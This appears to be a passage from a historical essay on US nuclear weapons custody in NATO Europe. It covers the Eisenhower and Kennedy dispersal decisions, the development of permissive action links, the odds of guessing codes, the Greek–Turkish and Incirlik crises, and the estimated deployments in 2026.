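The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in his 1999 book *A Constructed Peace* that Eisenhower wanted the allies to have effective control of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower hoped that Western Europe would eventually be able to defend itself without American troops, which it could not do if the United States controlled its nuclear weapons. If Trachtenberg is right, weak custody on the alert pads was close to what the President intended, and the legal language concealed a policy that Congress would not have approved.

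Eisenhower's public statements fit this. On 3 February 1960, the day after the Genie hearing, he told a press conference that the United States should not deny its allies weapons that the potential enemy already had. Ramey records that a newspaper story about the closed hearing, evidently well informed, had prompted the discussion. Anderson replied that afternoon that any sharing program would have to comply with the 1958 law unless Congress changed it. In late December the State Department told the committee that a law recognizing joint possession would be undesirable because it would limit American freedom of action. If the administration had believed its custody was exclusive, it could have said that such a law was unnecessary.

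The other explanation is haste and divided responsibility. Washington had issued little overall written guidance on these arrangements, and the Defense Department and the armed services sometimes acted independently of each other. The Joint Chiefs or SACEUR authorized the alert for tactical aircraft without the Secretary of Defense's specific approval, thinking that the NATO decision of December 1957 and the agreed principles of custody already covered it. The State Department had not seen the technical agreements. Each step had a plausible military reason, and no office had to decide whether the steps together still amounted to custody.

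The second account is better supported for the alert decision itself, because the record shows who made the decision and who did not review it. It doesn't rule out Trachtenberg's account. A President who wanted the allies to have more control had little reason to stop commanders who were giving it to them, and some reason to avoid a written order that Congress might ask to see. Eisenhower was also paying attention to the stockpile, since he personally reviewed and signed each authorization to disperse weapons. But the authorizations covered how many weapons went where, and signing them does not show that he had considered how one custodian would stop an aircraft. Most likely, Eisenhower's preferences made looser custody acceptable, and the commanders and officials below him determined how loose it became.

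### The freeze on weapons for allied forces

Eisenhower approved one more dispersal program on 16 January 1961, four days before he left office. On 7 February Graham, who had been on the inspection and was now the AEC's acting chairman, told Kennedy that the Commission would delay the program so that the new President could review it. The Commission was uneasy about sending more weapons abroad, particularly to Western Europe, and thought that moving more of them from its own storage sites to the military's would erode civilian control.

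The Joint Chiefs protested, but the AEC physically held the weapons, so they could not collect them until it made the transfer. The delay had less effect than it might have because production was far behind schedule. In the first eight and a half months of the fiscal year, the AEC had made only 49 percent of the weapons planned for the whole year. Even so, the episode shows that the AEC, as an independent custodian, could make the authorizer reconsider a decision before the weapons moved, which the detachments in Europe could not do.

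The AEC imposed the freeze eight days before Holifield sent the summary to the White House, so his report cannot have been the only cause, although some accounts credit it with the freeze. Graham, however, already knew what the inspectors had seen. In April Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric recommended continuing the program for American forces but sending no more weapons for allied forces until the administration had finished studying the question. Kennedy adopted that distinction on 20 May and asked for the results of the NATO strategy studies before dispersals for allies resumed. The AEC then released a first batch of weapons for American forces and withheld the rest until officials explained how large a reserve Kennedy wanted it to keep.

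The bombs already on allied aircraft stayed there. A policy Kennedy approved in April 1961 had called for quickly securing deployed weapons against unauthorized use. It also proposed barring local commanders from using them, even in self-defense, without explicit authority from the President or his delegate. On 31 August, as the Berlin crisis worsened, Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control in NATO Europe. According to OpEdNews, a task force under General Earle Partridge found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control, but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to other forces.

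Kennedy lifted the freeze in April 1962 through National Security Action Memorandum 143. According to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), a record of a meeting on 1 May, about 500 warheads had been in Europe for allied forces before the freeze. The Defense Department had proposed about 1,000 more: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for battlefield weapons and 480 for air defense. Only about one in eight of the proposed warheads was therefore for strike aircraft, which had caused most of the argument. Officials expected about 1,580 warheads to be in support of allied forces by July.

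Kennedy attached several conditions:

- Of the two-stage weapons, which are thermonuclear and generally much more powerful than single-stage ones, only those with lower yields could go.
- No two-stage weapon could be on an American or allied aircraft on quick reaction alert.
- Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being.
- Installing coded locks would have top priority, first on the Jupiters and then on other weapons.
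- All the dispersals would be open to review if NATO's strategy changed.

Gilpatric told the committee that dispersal of the new warheads would go ahead without waiting for the locks. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's new chairman, said that work on the Jupiters could begin later that summer. When a member of the committee's staff asked about publishing the custody rules for alert aircraft, officials replied that more detail would be undesirable until the locks had "made US custody more effective". This reply came close to conceding Holifield's point about the existing arrangement.

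Gilpatric also admitted that the government had put "the cart before the horse". It had sold or supplied aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear weapons to the allies, and then felt bound to provide the warheads. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, feared that refusing would divide NATO into a series of national nuclear forces. Senator Henry Jackson thought the dispersal was itself proliferation and asked why the allies' strike aircraft could not carry conventional bombs. Gilpatric and Bundy answered that it was too late to ask that of the allies. By then these commitments had narrowed the President's choice, although he still had full legal authority to withhold the weapons.

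The committee disliked the ban on two-stage weapons for American alert aircraft. The administration had applied one rule to everyone because it thought NATO forces with the same mission should have similar weapons. Holifield thought a weapon on an American aircraft with an American crew posed no custody problem, so restricting it only reduced readiness. OpEdNews reports that committee members supported the restriction on allied fighter-bombers, doubted that the alert force should be enlarged, and wanted weapons moved back from the front. They feared that local commanders about to be overrun might decide on their own to fire.

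Two more memoranda followed in October 1962. Memorandum 197 addressed the problem Gilpatric had described by setting a procedure for approving nuclear delivery systems for allies before officials committed the United States to support them. Memorandum 199, issued on 25 October during the Cuban missile crisis, relaxed the roughly six-month-old ban on loading two-stage weapons onto alert aircraft under SACEUR's command.

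## Permissive action links: a lock that separates holding a weapon from being able to use it

In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), which make a weapon hard to use even if someone gets past the guards and takes it. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's Nuclear Matters Handbook, defines a PAL as a device, in or attached to a nuclear weapon system, that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code or combination.

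American custodians had already applied this principle by withholding an arming plug, but they had to store the plug near the weapon to insert it within minutes. A code is information, so its holder can keep it in another country and send it in seconds. With a PAL, the bomb could stay on an alert aircraft, and a pilot who took off without permission could not arm it.

A PAL could therefore make a stolen weapon useless to the thief, which the rule about an act of force did not require. It also made the guards' job easier, because even if they lost the fight, they might have delayed the attackers long enough for help to arrive before the attackers could open the lock.

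Modern American weapons also contain safety devices that work in a similar way but protect against accidents. They keep electrical energy away from the detonators until they receive a particular series of pulses, which lightning or a fire is extremely unlikely to produce. The series need not be secret, unlike a PAL code, because it isn't meant to stop people from using the weapon.

### From the laboratories to Europe

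The weapons laboratories studied locks before the government asked for them. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, built several combination locks, and some were being tested in Europe by 1959. The work stayed small until 1960, when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked Agnew and another physicist, John Foster, to study the idea. The subcommittee that toured NATO bases that winter recommended the locks, and Sandia showed Congress a prototype in the spring of 1961.

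The device's early name did not help win support for it. In a September 1962 hearing transcript held by the National Security Archive, Holifield at one point called it the "Prescribed Action Link". *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link". Whichever name came first, officials settled on "Permissive", which sounded less like a restriction on the armed services.

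The *NSAM List*, a register of Kennedy's national security memoranda, records two issued on 6 April 1961, one on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use and the other on SACEUR's procedures for ordering their use. That autumn the White House hoped the new locks could be in use during the Berlin crisis, but they were not ready.

The main decision came a year later, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as National Security Action Memorandum 160. Kennedy issued it on 6 June and attached a review by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

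1. It could stop a single mentally disturbed person. Wiesner thought existing measures had at least partly done so.
2. It could meet the legal and political requirements of American control, a question he left outside his review.
3. It could prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. It could ensure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized.

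Wiesner wrote that the locks could not fully achieve the fourth purpose without further development, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. That purpose covered the subcommittee's worry that rebellious officers might seize weapons, so the first locks only partly protected against the danger that had prompted Congress to ask for them. Wiesner did expect them to give "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and to deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons.

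The AEC recommended an electromechanical lock for bombs and longer-range missile warheads. Some bombs could not easily take one, so a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for their arming plug until something better was available. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and 8-inch shells, would be kept in safes that destroyed their contents if someone forced the safes open. The program had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that troops might use close to the front.

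Wiesner gave Kennedy five options:

| Weapons to receive locks | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied alert aircraft, four per squadron | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
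| The same, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| The same, plus American systems in Britain and aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the last and broadest option. More than half of its cost was for locks on weapons held by American forces. He also ordered urgent research on more advanced locks. Wiesner wanted future weapons to have an electronic lock built into their circuits, so that the lock would always be available to use.

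In September 1962, the Joint Committee was still discussing a request for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks, so accounts that say the conversion was finished that month cannot be right. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* records that Glenn Seaborg of the AEC had told the committee in May that the Jupiters might all have locks by the end of the year or by the following fall. Strike aircraft and the Sergeant and Pershing missiles would come next. The Jupiters left Europe in the spring of 1963, before the June date in Wiesner's quickest option.

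The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made the program one of the government's most urgent on 22 March 1963. On 13 November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for setting nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of the procedures for permissive action links. Besides installing the hardware, officials had to decide who would keep the codes and when to send them.

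### The military's objections

Officers disliked the suggestion that the American military could not be trusted, and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their purpose.

At the September 1962 hearing, Lemnitzer, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted that the locks were useful where foreigners might get at a weapon. But he said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops left with useless weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. He warned that a device the government hurried into service could leave the forces "disarmed in effect".

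Wiesner had tried to answer both points in advance. He thought the hardware was too simple to affect a weapon's inherent reliability. On communications, he wrote that it should be possible to send a combination wherever an order to use the weapons could be sent, and that any real control required such an order anyway.

Wiesner's answer works for a unit that would never use a weapon without a message from above. If the message cannot get through, that unit is supposed to hold its fire with or without a lock. The answer is weaker for a unit that might receive a valid order without the code, for example over an improvised telephone line. It fails for commanders who expected to act on their own judgment or on authority delegated in advance, because the lock would stop them unless they already had the codes. The objection was therefore partly about reliability and partly about how tightly Washington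 should control a war.

Holifield's committee shared some of Lemnitzer's concern. It had championed the locks but thought the administration was going too far by including weapons on American ships, where no ally could reach them. It also wanted operating experience before the government fitted locks to every type of weapon.

Bellovin, a computer security researcher who studied the public record on PALs, argues that the generals came to accept the locks because they could then disperse tactical weapons more widely and place them nearer the front. Weapons there were at high risk of capture early in a Soviet invasion. The locks made it less likely that a desperate junior officer would fire a weapon without permission or that the enemy would use one it had captured. This explanation is plausible, but Lemnitzer did not mention it in September 1962. He still treated the lock mainly as a safeguard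 against foreigners, and he thought it might reduce his own forces' flexibility.

In a 2004 email titled *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin wrote that permissive action links (PALs) were meant to deal with physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. The 1962 record does not support so narrow an account. Wiesner explicitly included unauthorized use by "our own" forces, and Kennedy funded locks for American forces' weapons as well. There is better support for Bellovin's argument that control over weapons in allied hands was the original political motive, and that Kennedy could not have sold the idea to Congress as a check on American generals.

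### From combination locks to electronic switches

*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons: The Evolution of Permissive Action Links* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) is a book-length history of the device. The main types differed in how many digits the code had and in what happened when someone entered a wrong code.

| Type | Code | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three numbers at first, later five | Blocked the normal way of using the weapon |
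| Category A | Four digits | Put an electromechanical switch in missile warheads |
| Category B | Four digits | Could work through a controller in an aircraft cockpit |
| Category C | Six digits | Allowed only a limited number of tries |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepted several codes, including ones for training or disabling |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Disabled the weapon after repeated wrong entries |

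The services could give two people overlapping parts of a five-number lock combination, so that neither could open the lock alone. Later locks could respond to different codes for different groups of weapons, so a commander could unlock only the weapons needed for one strike.

The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes coded switches as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls". The catalog date must be too early, because the document mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. When it was written, nuclear artillery shells, demolition charges and the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles still had mechanical locks. Some of these were the weapons that troops were most likely to lose in a retreat, so the argument about forward deployment applied most strongly to weapons with the simplest locks.

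Installation went much more slowly than Wiesner had planned. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, according to Bellovin, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Wiesner had proposed those locks as an interim measure, but the last of them stayed in service until about 1987. Since the early 2000s, a computerized code management system has made it easier to recode and manage PAL-equipped weapons.

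The handbook describes two other features that can make a weapon unusable. Command disablement lets a person disable essential components without an explosion. An active protection system automatically damages or destroys critical components if it senses an attempt to reach them, which is the kind of mechanism Wiesner had thought necessary for his fourth purpose. Neither feature is on every American weapon.

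### Why the number of tries matters

A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the code is random and a captor gets ten different tries before the lock shuts him out, his chance of finding it is one in 100,000. With a four-digit code it would be one in 1,000, and with a twelve-digit code, one in 100 billion.

A four-digit code offers much less protection without a limit on tries. At one try every ten seconds, a captor could go through all 10,000 combinations in less than 28 hours. The limit protects the weapon even if he has plenty of time.

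A lock that accepts more than one code is easier to open by guessing. One type had six codes, any of which would permit arming, so ten random tries had about a 1 in 16,700 chance of success. That is still a small chance, and the extra codes gave commanders more flexibility in deciding which weapons to unlock.

Capturing several weapons also improves an attacker's chance of guessing a code. If someone seizes 100 weapons with separate random six-digit codes and makes ten tries on each, he has about one chance in 1,000 of opening at least one. If all 100 share a code, his chance of finding it is the same, but success would open every weapon he had not already locked out. Separate codes therefore limit the damage from a lucky guess, and they limit the damage from a leaked code even more.

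Lockout can also prevent authorized use. A tired custodian may mistype the code, and a saboteur could enter wrong codes on purpose, so a very strict lock may give an enemy an easy way to disarm the force. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) calls deliberate lockout "denial of authorized use" and requires protection against it as well as against unauthorized use.

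### Delay and recovery

Official descriptions of PALs are cautious about how long a lock can hold. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes them as delaying deliberate unauthorized acts. Bellovin found that people could have bypassed early PALs with difficulty, but that the newest type appeared to be impossible to bypass. He had no security clearance, so he based his judgment of the newest type on public sources.

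Delay is useful only if the owner uses the time to respond. The current American security standard requires the custodian first to deny access to a weapon and, if that fails, to regain control immediately. Let C be the time from the start of an attack until the captors have a weapon they can detonate, and let R be the time from the start of the attack until the owner has recovered the weapon, destroyed it or made it useless. The weapon is secure against that attack if C is greater than R.

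The following numbers are invented. The guards hold off the attackers for 20 minutes, and the attackers need another 10 minutes to prepare an unlocked weapon. The owner learns of the attack after 5 minutes, takes two hours to bring up a relief force and needs another hour to retake the site.

| Arrangement | Captors' time, C | Owner's time, R | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard, no lock | 30 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes | No |
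| Larger guard that holds for an hour, no lock | 1 hour 10 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes | No |
| Small guard, and a lock that takes 12 hours to defeat | 12 hours 30 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes | Yes |
| The same lock, but the captors take the weapon away and the owner needs three days to find it | 12 hours 30 minutes | 72 hours | No |
| Small guard, no lock, but custodians can disable the weapon within 5 minutes of the alarm | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | Yes |
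| Weapon taken away, but tampering destroys parts that take 30 days to replace | 30 days | 72 hours | Yes |

Guards and locks both lengthen C. In this example, guards without a lock would have to hold out for almost three hours, which might take a far larger force. Guards can also shorten R by raising the alarm sooner, and a reserve stationed nearby shortens it further. Custodians who disable a weapon themselves also shorten R, because the owner no longer has to retake the site before the captors can use the weapon. Automatic disabling lengthens C instead, and does not depend on anyone being alive to give an order.

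The fourth row shows why a lock that looks strong on a guarded base may be weak elsewhere. The Department of Energy uses "recapture" for regaining a weapon still inside the site and "recovery" for regaining one that has left it. A custodian relying on recapture can accept a lock that holds for hours, but he needs one that holds for days or longer if he might realistically have to recover the weapon.

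On an ally's base, R also includes the time needed for political decisions. If the captors were the host's own troops, Washington would have to find out who was in charge and then decide whether to negotiate or fight on an ally's territory. Even a lock that held for longer than the longest military estimate might fail if talks between the governments lasted a week.

### Who held the codes

A PAL separates holding a weapon from being able to use it only if the holder does not have the code. Wiesner pointed out that officials could keep the code at any level of command, from a distant headquarters down to the American custodial officer beside the weapon. He wrote that they could send it to that officer if circumstances demanded and "revert to the state of readiness and control" that existed before the locks.

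This made the program easier for the military to accept, but it also meant that the weapons' security depended on who held the code as well as on the lock. Washington could keep the code, and with it the decision to use the weapon, or give both to a captain. In the second case, the lock would stop an ally who seized the bomb, but the captain could open it, and so could anyone who forced him to reveal the code.

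According to Bellovin, air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form. The President carries separate codes that identify him and let him authorize an attack but do not unlock a bomb. Bellovin suggests that the order to use weapons might itself contain the key for decrypting the PAL codes at the base. A captured base would then hold only encrypted codes, and the message from headquarters could stay short. A classified technical manual contains the detailed rules for handling the codes.

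Before PALs, a release order gave the custodian permission to hand over or enable the weapon, but he was physically able to do so without the order. With a PAL and a code held elsewhere, the order has to include the code he needs to enable the weapon. A general on the telephone can no longer get the weapon armed just by convincing the custodian that the President has agreed. A disloyal custodian is also less dangerous, because he does not have the code.

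NATO procedure in the 1990s also separated the authority to transfer a weapon to an allied unit from the authority to release it for use. According to the 1996 Department of Defense manual, American commanders would send the custodians both, normally together. If transfer authority came first, the Americans kept custody until release, so an ally could physically hold a weapon that nobody had yet authorized it to use. A lock on the weapon makes that interval safer than it would have been in 1960.

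Digital signatures, a form of public-key cryptography, let a recipient check who sent a message, such as an arming code. At a colloquium in the 1990s, Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency, claimed that memorandum 160 had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Bellovin investigated the claim and found nothing conclusive. He thinks the agency may have invented digital signatures to authenticate arming codes, but he found no sign that PALs used public-key methods. According to his research, engineers built a prototype that did in the late 1980s, but the services never deployed it.

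### What a PAL cannot do

A locked bomb, like one without its arming plug, still contains nuclear material that a thief could try to extract or scatter, so the owner has to recover the material even if the firing components have been disabled.

Like a custodian authenticating a message, a PAL also doesn't check whether an order is lawful or wise. It accepts the right code from anyone, so it concentrates power in whoever holds the codes. This is an advantage if the code holders are more trustworthy than the many units holding weapons, but it gives no protection against the code holders themselves.

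The Soviet Union relied more heavily on people to prevent unauthorized use. Bellovin reports that it declined PAL technology when the United States offered it in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the KGB and a political officer all took part in controlling its weapons. They could check one another in a way that a lock cannot, but they could also agree to act together, which takes time.

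The lock's protection ends once someone enters the code. An article in War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards focus on preventing use before the President authorizes it, and argues that the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike. Commanders who expect to lose contact with headquarters also have reason to ask for the codes early. If the President agrees, he gives up the lock's protection during a crisis, when he is most likely to need it.

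The lock itself may be faulty or compromised. Mechanical combination locks had fewer features, but they had no software for an enemy to alter. The Department of Energy now requires protection against malicious supplier components that could override use controls, and the same concern would apply to coded locks on AI hardware. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* announced a revision to cover digital threats in the military's basic standards, which had changed little since 1960.

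### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, wrote that Strategic Air Command set the launch code for Minuteman missiles to 00000000 because it feared its crews might not receive the codes in a crisis. According to him, the launch checklist required crews to confirm that setting, and the practice lasted until 1977.

The Minutemen were long-range missiles in silos in the United States, under American crews. They were not part of NATO's dual-key custody, so Blair's claim is not evidence about the codes on bombs in Europe. Bellovin criticized Blair for confusing PALs, which are part of the weapon, with controls on the missile that launches it. A launch control does not protect a warhead once someone removes it from the missile.

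Some of the confusion comes from official usage. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) used the language of PALs when officials postponed a decision on the missile until they had a feasibility report. The handbook also defines a PAL to include devices that prevent "launching", but it treats the launch codes for long-range missiles as a separate system, which is clearer.

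The Air Force has denied the story. It told the House Armed Services Committee, in a statement that became public in 2014, that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, evidently rejecting Blair's account. Some readers take the statement to mean only that no crew had ever launched a missile with that code, which would leave his account intact, but this reading is strained because Blair had never claimed that a crew had. The public record is not enough to settle who is right. Bellovin was not surprised by Blair's claim, given how much the Pentagon worried that a malfunction would keep it from using its weapons.

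If Blair is right, the locks on the missiles worked but prevented almost nothing. Someone with ten tries at a random eight-digit code would have one chance in ten million of guessing it, but the crews had the combination on their checklist. Strategic Air Command was the organization the locks were meant to restrain, yet it also chose the code, so it could defeat their purpose without altering the hardware.

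## Custody on another state's base: crises, security failures and the arrangement in 2026

Coded locks limited what an ally could do with an American bomb, but the Americans guarding it still relied on the host for electricity, roads, airspace and outer security. This dependence became a serious worry in 1974, when Greece and Turkey came close to war, and again in July 2016, when part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow the government.

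### Greece and Turkey, 1974

On 15 July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup against the president of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. The military government collapsed within days. After a second Turkish offensive in August, the new civilian government withdrew Greek forces from NATO's integrated military command.

Greece and Turkey both had American nuclear weapons for use by their own forces. The stockpile's planners had worried about an ally firing too early in a war with the Soviet Union. Now two allies might fight each other, and one of them had no settled government for several days. Some of the weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no coded lock, as Bellovin found, so control of those weapons depended on guards, custodians and the need for a release order.

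Later accounts report that the Americans took the bombs off Greek alert aircraft and put them back in storage, and that bombs were also removed from Turkish alert aircraft. The war, the fall of the Greek government and the break with NATO's command are thoroughly documented, but the removal of the bombs is less so. The custodians' orders for handling resistance are not public.

If those accounts are right, Washington acted sensibly. Moving a bomb from an aircraft to a guarded site restored most of the barriers that the alert had removed, and the loss of readiness mattered little because the immediate danger was not a Soviet attack. But the Americans needed the host to let them approach its armed aircraft and unload them. Neither ally is known to have refused, so the crisis tested whether Washington would pull the weapons back in time, but not what a small detachment could have done if a squadron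 commander had said no.

The dispute also showed that a host could pressure the United States without touching a weapon. Congress imposed an arms embargo on Turkey in February 1975. That July, Turkey took control of American installations on its territory and suspended their activities, but allowed NATO work at Incirlik to continue.

### Incirlik, July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, Turkish officers seized aircraft, tanks and bridges in an attempt to take power. Incirlik, a Turkish base in the country's south, held an estimated 50 American nuclear bombs. Turkish officials said tanker aircraft from the base had refueled F-16s flown by the plotters.

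The next day Turkey closed the airspace around the base and cut off its commercial electricity. The Americans ran their part of the base on generators for nearly a week. On 17 July the Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and allowed American flights against the Islamic State to resume. According to press reports, he had asked the Americans for asylum and they had refused.

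American and Turkish officials confirmed the power cut, the closed airspace and the arrest. The United States does not confirm that it keeps bombs at Incirlik, so the figure of 50 is an outside estimate. No public evidence shows that anyone tried to reach the bombs.

Several controls were still in place. The bombs were in underground vaults, and a new security perimeter had been built the year before around 21 of the 33 shelters with vaults, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe*. The custodians were armed, and the weapons had coded locks. None of the bombs was meant for delivery by Turkish aircraft, so no Turkish squadron on the base was waiting for an American release.

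The weakness was outside the fence, in the uncertainty over who controlled the Turkish forces. The Turkish officer in charge of the host's side of the base was accused of joining the plot, and the legitimate government cut the power to the base, apparently to stop the plotters from using it. For several hours, an American commander could not have been sure which Turkish orders were lawful, or whether troops approaching the shelters had come to protect them or to take them.

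The United States could not realistically have removed the bombs either. The C-17A is the only American transport aircraft authorized to carry them, and none could have flown in or out without Turkish permission while the airspace was closed. How quickly the United States could recover bombs from the vaults therefore depended on Turkey, even though the locks and guards did not.

Washington raised the base's security level and, as far as outsiders can tell, left the weapons there. Kristensen and colleagues note later reports that the Pentagon had reviewed plans to remove them because of security concerns. Senior US Air Force officials visited in July 2023 to discuss the "surety mission", the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control, which strongly implies that the bombs were still there. The current estimate for Incirlik is 20 to 30 bombs, down from 90 in 2000, but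 no public evidence links the reduction to the coup.

The United States' removal of its bombs from Turkish-run bases in the 1990s may have mattered more than anything the custodians did during the week of the 2016 coup. The plotters ran the coup from one of those bases, Akıncı, near Ankara, where the United States had kept bombs for Turkish aircraft. Had the bombs still been there, an American detachment would have been inside the plotters' headquarters, beside a squadron trained to deliver its weapons.

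### Failures of ordinary security

In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The episode involved only the US Air Force, and it led to a review of how the service handled nuclear weapons everywhere.

The Air Force's Blue Ribbon Review, completed in February 2008, found that most of the nuclear sites in Europe would need significant additional resources to meet the Defense Department's security requirements. It described problems with fences, lighting, support buildings and security systems. It also found that the guards, facilities and equipment contributed by the host varied from country to country, and it recommended looking at consolidation. Its findings also included the short-service conscripts and the American airmen without backup described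 earlier.

The reviewers measured the sites against a written standard and published no test of what an attacker could have done. A site that failed because its lights were old could still be hard to rob, and guards at a site that passed could hesitate to fire on their own countrymen. The findings are still good evidence that the United States could not make its hosts provide equal protection, since it had set the requirements and most sites fell short of them.

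On 31 January 2010, members of the peace group Vredesactie climbed the outer fence of Kleine Brogel air base in Belgium, crossed the runway and walked among aircraft shelters, filming as they went. They said they were inside for about an hour before a single Belgian soldier stopped them. The Belgian Defense Ministry replied that they had never come near a sensitive area. Kristensen, who studied the film, also concluded that the activists had not reached the group of shelters where the bombs were probably kept.

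The intrusion tested only the host's outer fence and patrols, which failed badly, and not the vaults, the locks or the American guards. The intruders were unarmed and wanted to be filmed and arrested, so they were also a poor stand-in for a trained team with explosives. But an hour is a long time when the defense depends on delaying intruders and recovering weapons. The American guards inside need early warning to call for help, and the fence and patrols gave them none.

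The host countries and the United States have since rebuilt much of this outer layer. Kristensen and colleagues list a new perimeter around the vault shelters at Büchel, a double fence at Ghedi, and new underground cables and alarm displays at Kleine Brogel. NATO approved $385 million for such work at its storage sites, partly to meet stricter American standards. In November 2024 it added an initial $500 million for nuclear command, control and consultation systems.

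### What an unbroken record can prove

No one is known to have used an American nuclear weapon in Europe without authorization, or to have seized and kept one. That record covers many years and a large arsenal, which in 1971 included more than 7,000 weapons on bases in seven countries. It is good evidence that the arrangement did not fail by itself under ordinary conditions with friendly hosts.

The record is much weaker evidence of how custody would hold up against a determined attempt to take the bombs, because there seem to have been hardly any. Neither Greece nor Turkey is known to have tried in 1974, and neither side in the 2016 coup is known to have tried. Even if custody had faced five serious, independent attempts and held each time, a system that fails against 45 percent of such attempts would still produce that perfect record about one time in twenty. If there have been no attempts,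 we cannot use the record to estimate how often custody would fail against one.

Governments also have strong reasons to hide failures. London and Washington played down the accidental arming of a Thor in 1960, and the public learned of it much later. If a custodian talked an angry officer out of approaching an aircraft, there may be no declassified report of it. The public record probably omits some near misses, though a missing bomb or an unauthorized explosion would have been far harder to hide.

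Even a complete record would not show which control prevented theft. An allied officer who wanted a bomb faced American guards, often a lock, his own superiors and the prospect of losing his country's main protector. Most allied officers also had no wish to start a nuclear war. Any one of these might have been enough, in which case the others were never tested. No known theft occurred in the years before coded locks either, which suggests that allied discipline and politics were a large part of the reason, and that the hardware mattered less than it might appear.

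### Bombs and bases in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 100 to 120 American nuclear bombs are in Europe, at six or seven bases in five or six countries. It is uncertain whether Lakenheath in England is one of the bases. The table shows the situation as Kristensen and colleagues described it in December 2025.

| Base | Estimated bombs | Aircraft that would deliver them |
|---|---|---|
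| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian F-16s, with F-35As due from 2027 |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch F-35As, since June 2024 |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German Tornados, with F-35As due from 2027 |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian Tornados, with F-35As to follow |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American F-16s |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American aircraft, which would have to fly in |
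| Lakenheath, Britain | Uncertain | American aircraft |
| Marham, Britain | None yet | British F-35As, in the 2030s |

By these figures, only about half the bombs are under full dual-key custody, meaning the planned delivery needs an ally's aircraft and crew. The 40 to 60 at Aviano and Incirlik are American weapons stored on foreign soil for American aircraft. Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check* describes American nuclear sharing as requiring permission from both the ally and Washington, but in practice that is true only where the ally flies the aircraft.

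All the bombs are now B61-12s, which have a guided tail kit that makes them more accurate than the B61s they replaced, although older aircraft cannot use the guidance. The United States finished producing and deploying the B61-12 in 2024, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Every ally with a current strike role is replacing its aircraft with the F-35A, a stealthy American fighter that can use the guidance. Turkey is not buying the F-35A, and its F-16s have only a contingency role. The vaults at Greek and Turkish national bases are empty, so neither side in the 1974 crisis now has American bombs set aside for its own squadrons.

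The new aircraft and bomb do not change who holds the weapon or who may release it. They may make the ally more dependent on the United States, which supplies much of the aircraft's software and many of its parts, and so give Washington more ways to restrain that ally. Such pressure would work over months, so it would not stop an aircraft that was ready to take off.

Analysts disagree about whether US nuclear bombs have returned to RAF Lakenheath. The United States withdrew its last ones from Britain in about 2007 or 2008. The Substack writer walberque, in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, dates their return to 15–18 July 2025 and argues that Washington moved them in plain view so that others would notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Incomplete Upgrades at RAF Lakenheath Raise Questions About Suspected US Nuclear Deployment* accepts that there were strong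 signs of a transfer, but points out that the permanent security perimeter found at other nuclear bases was unfinished. Observers can see a flight but not its cargo, so the evidence shows at most that a delivery was probable.

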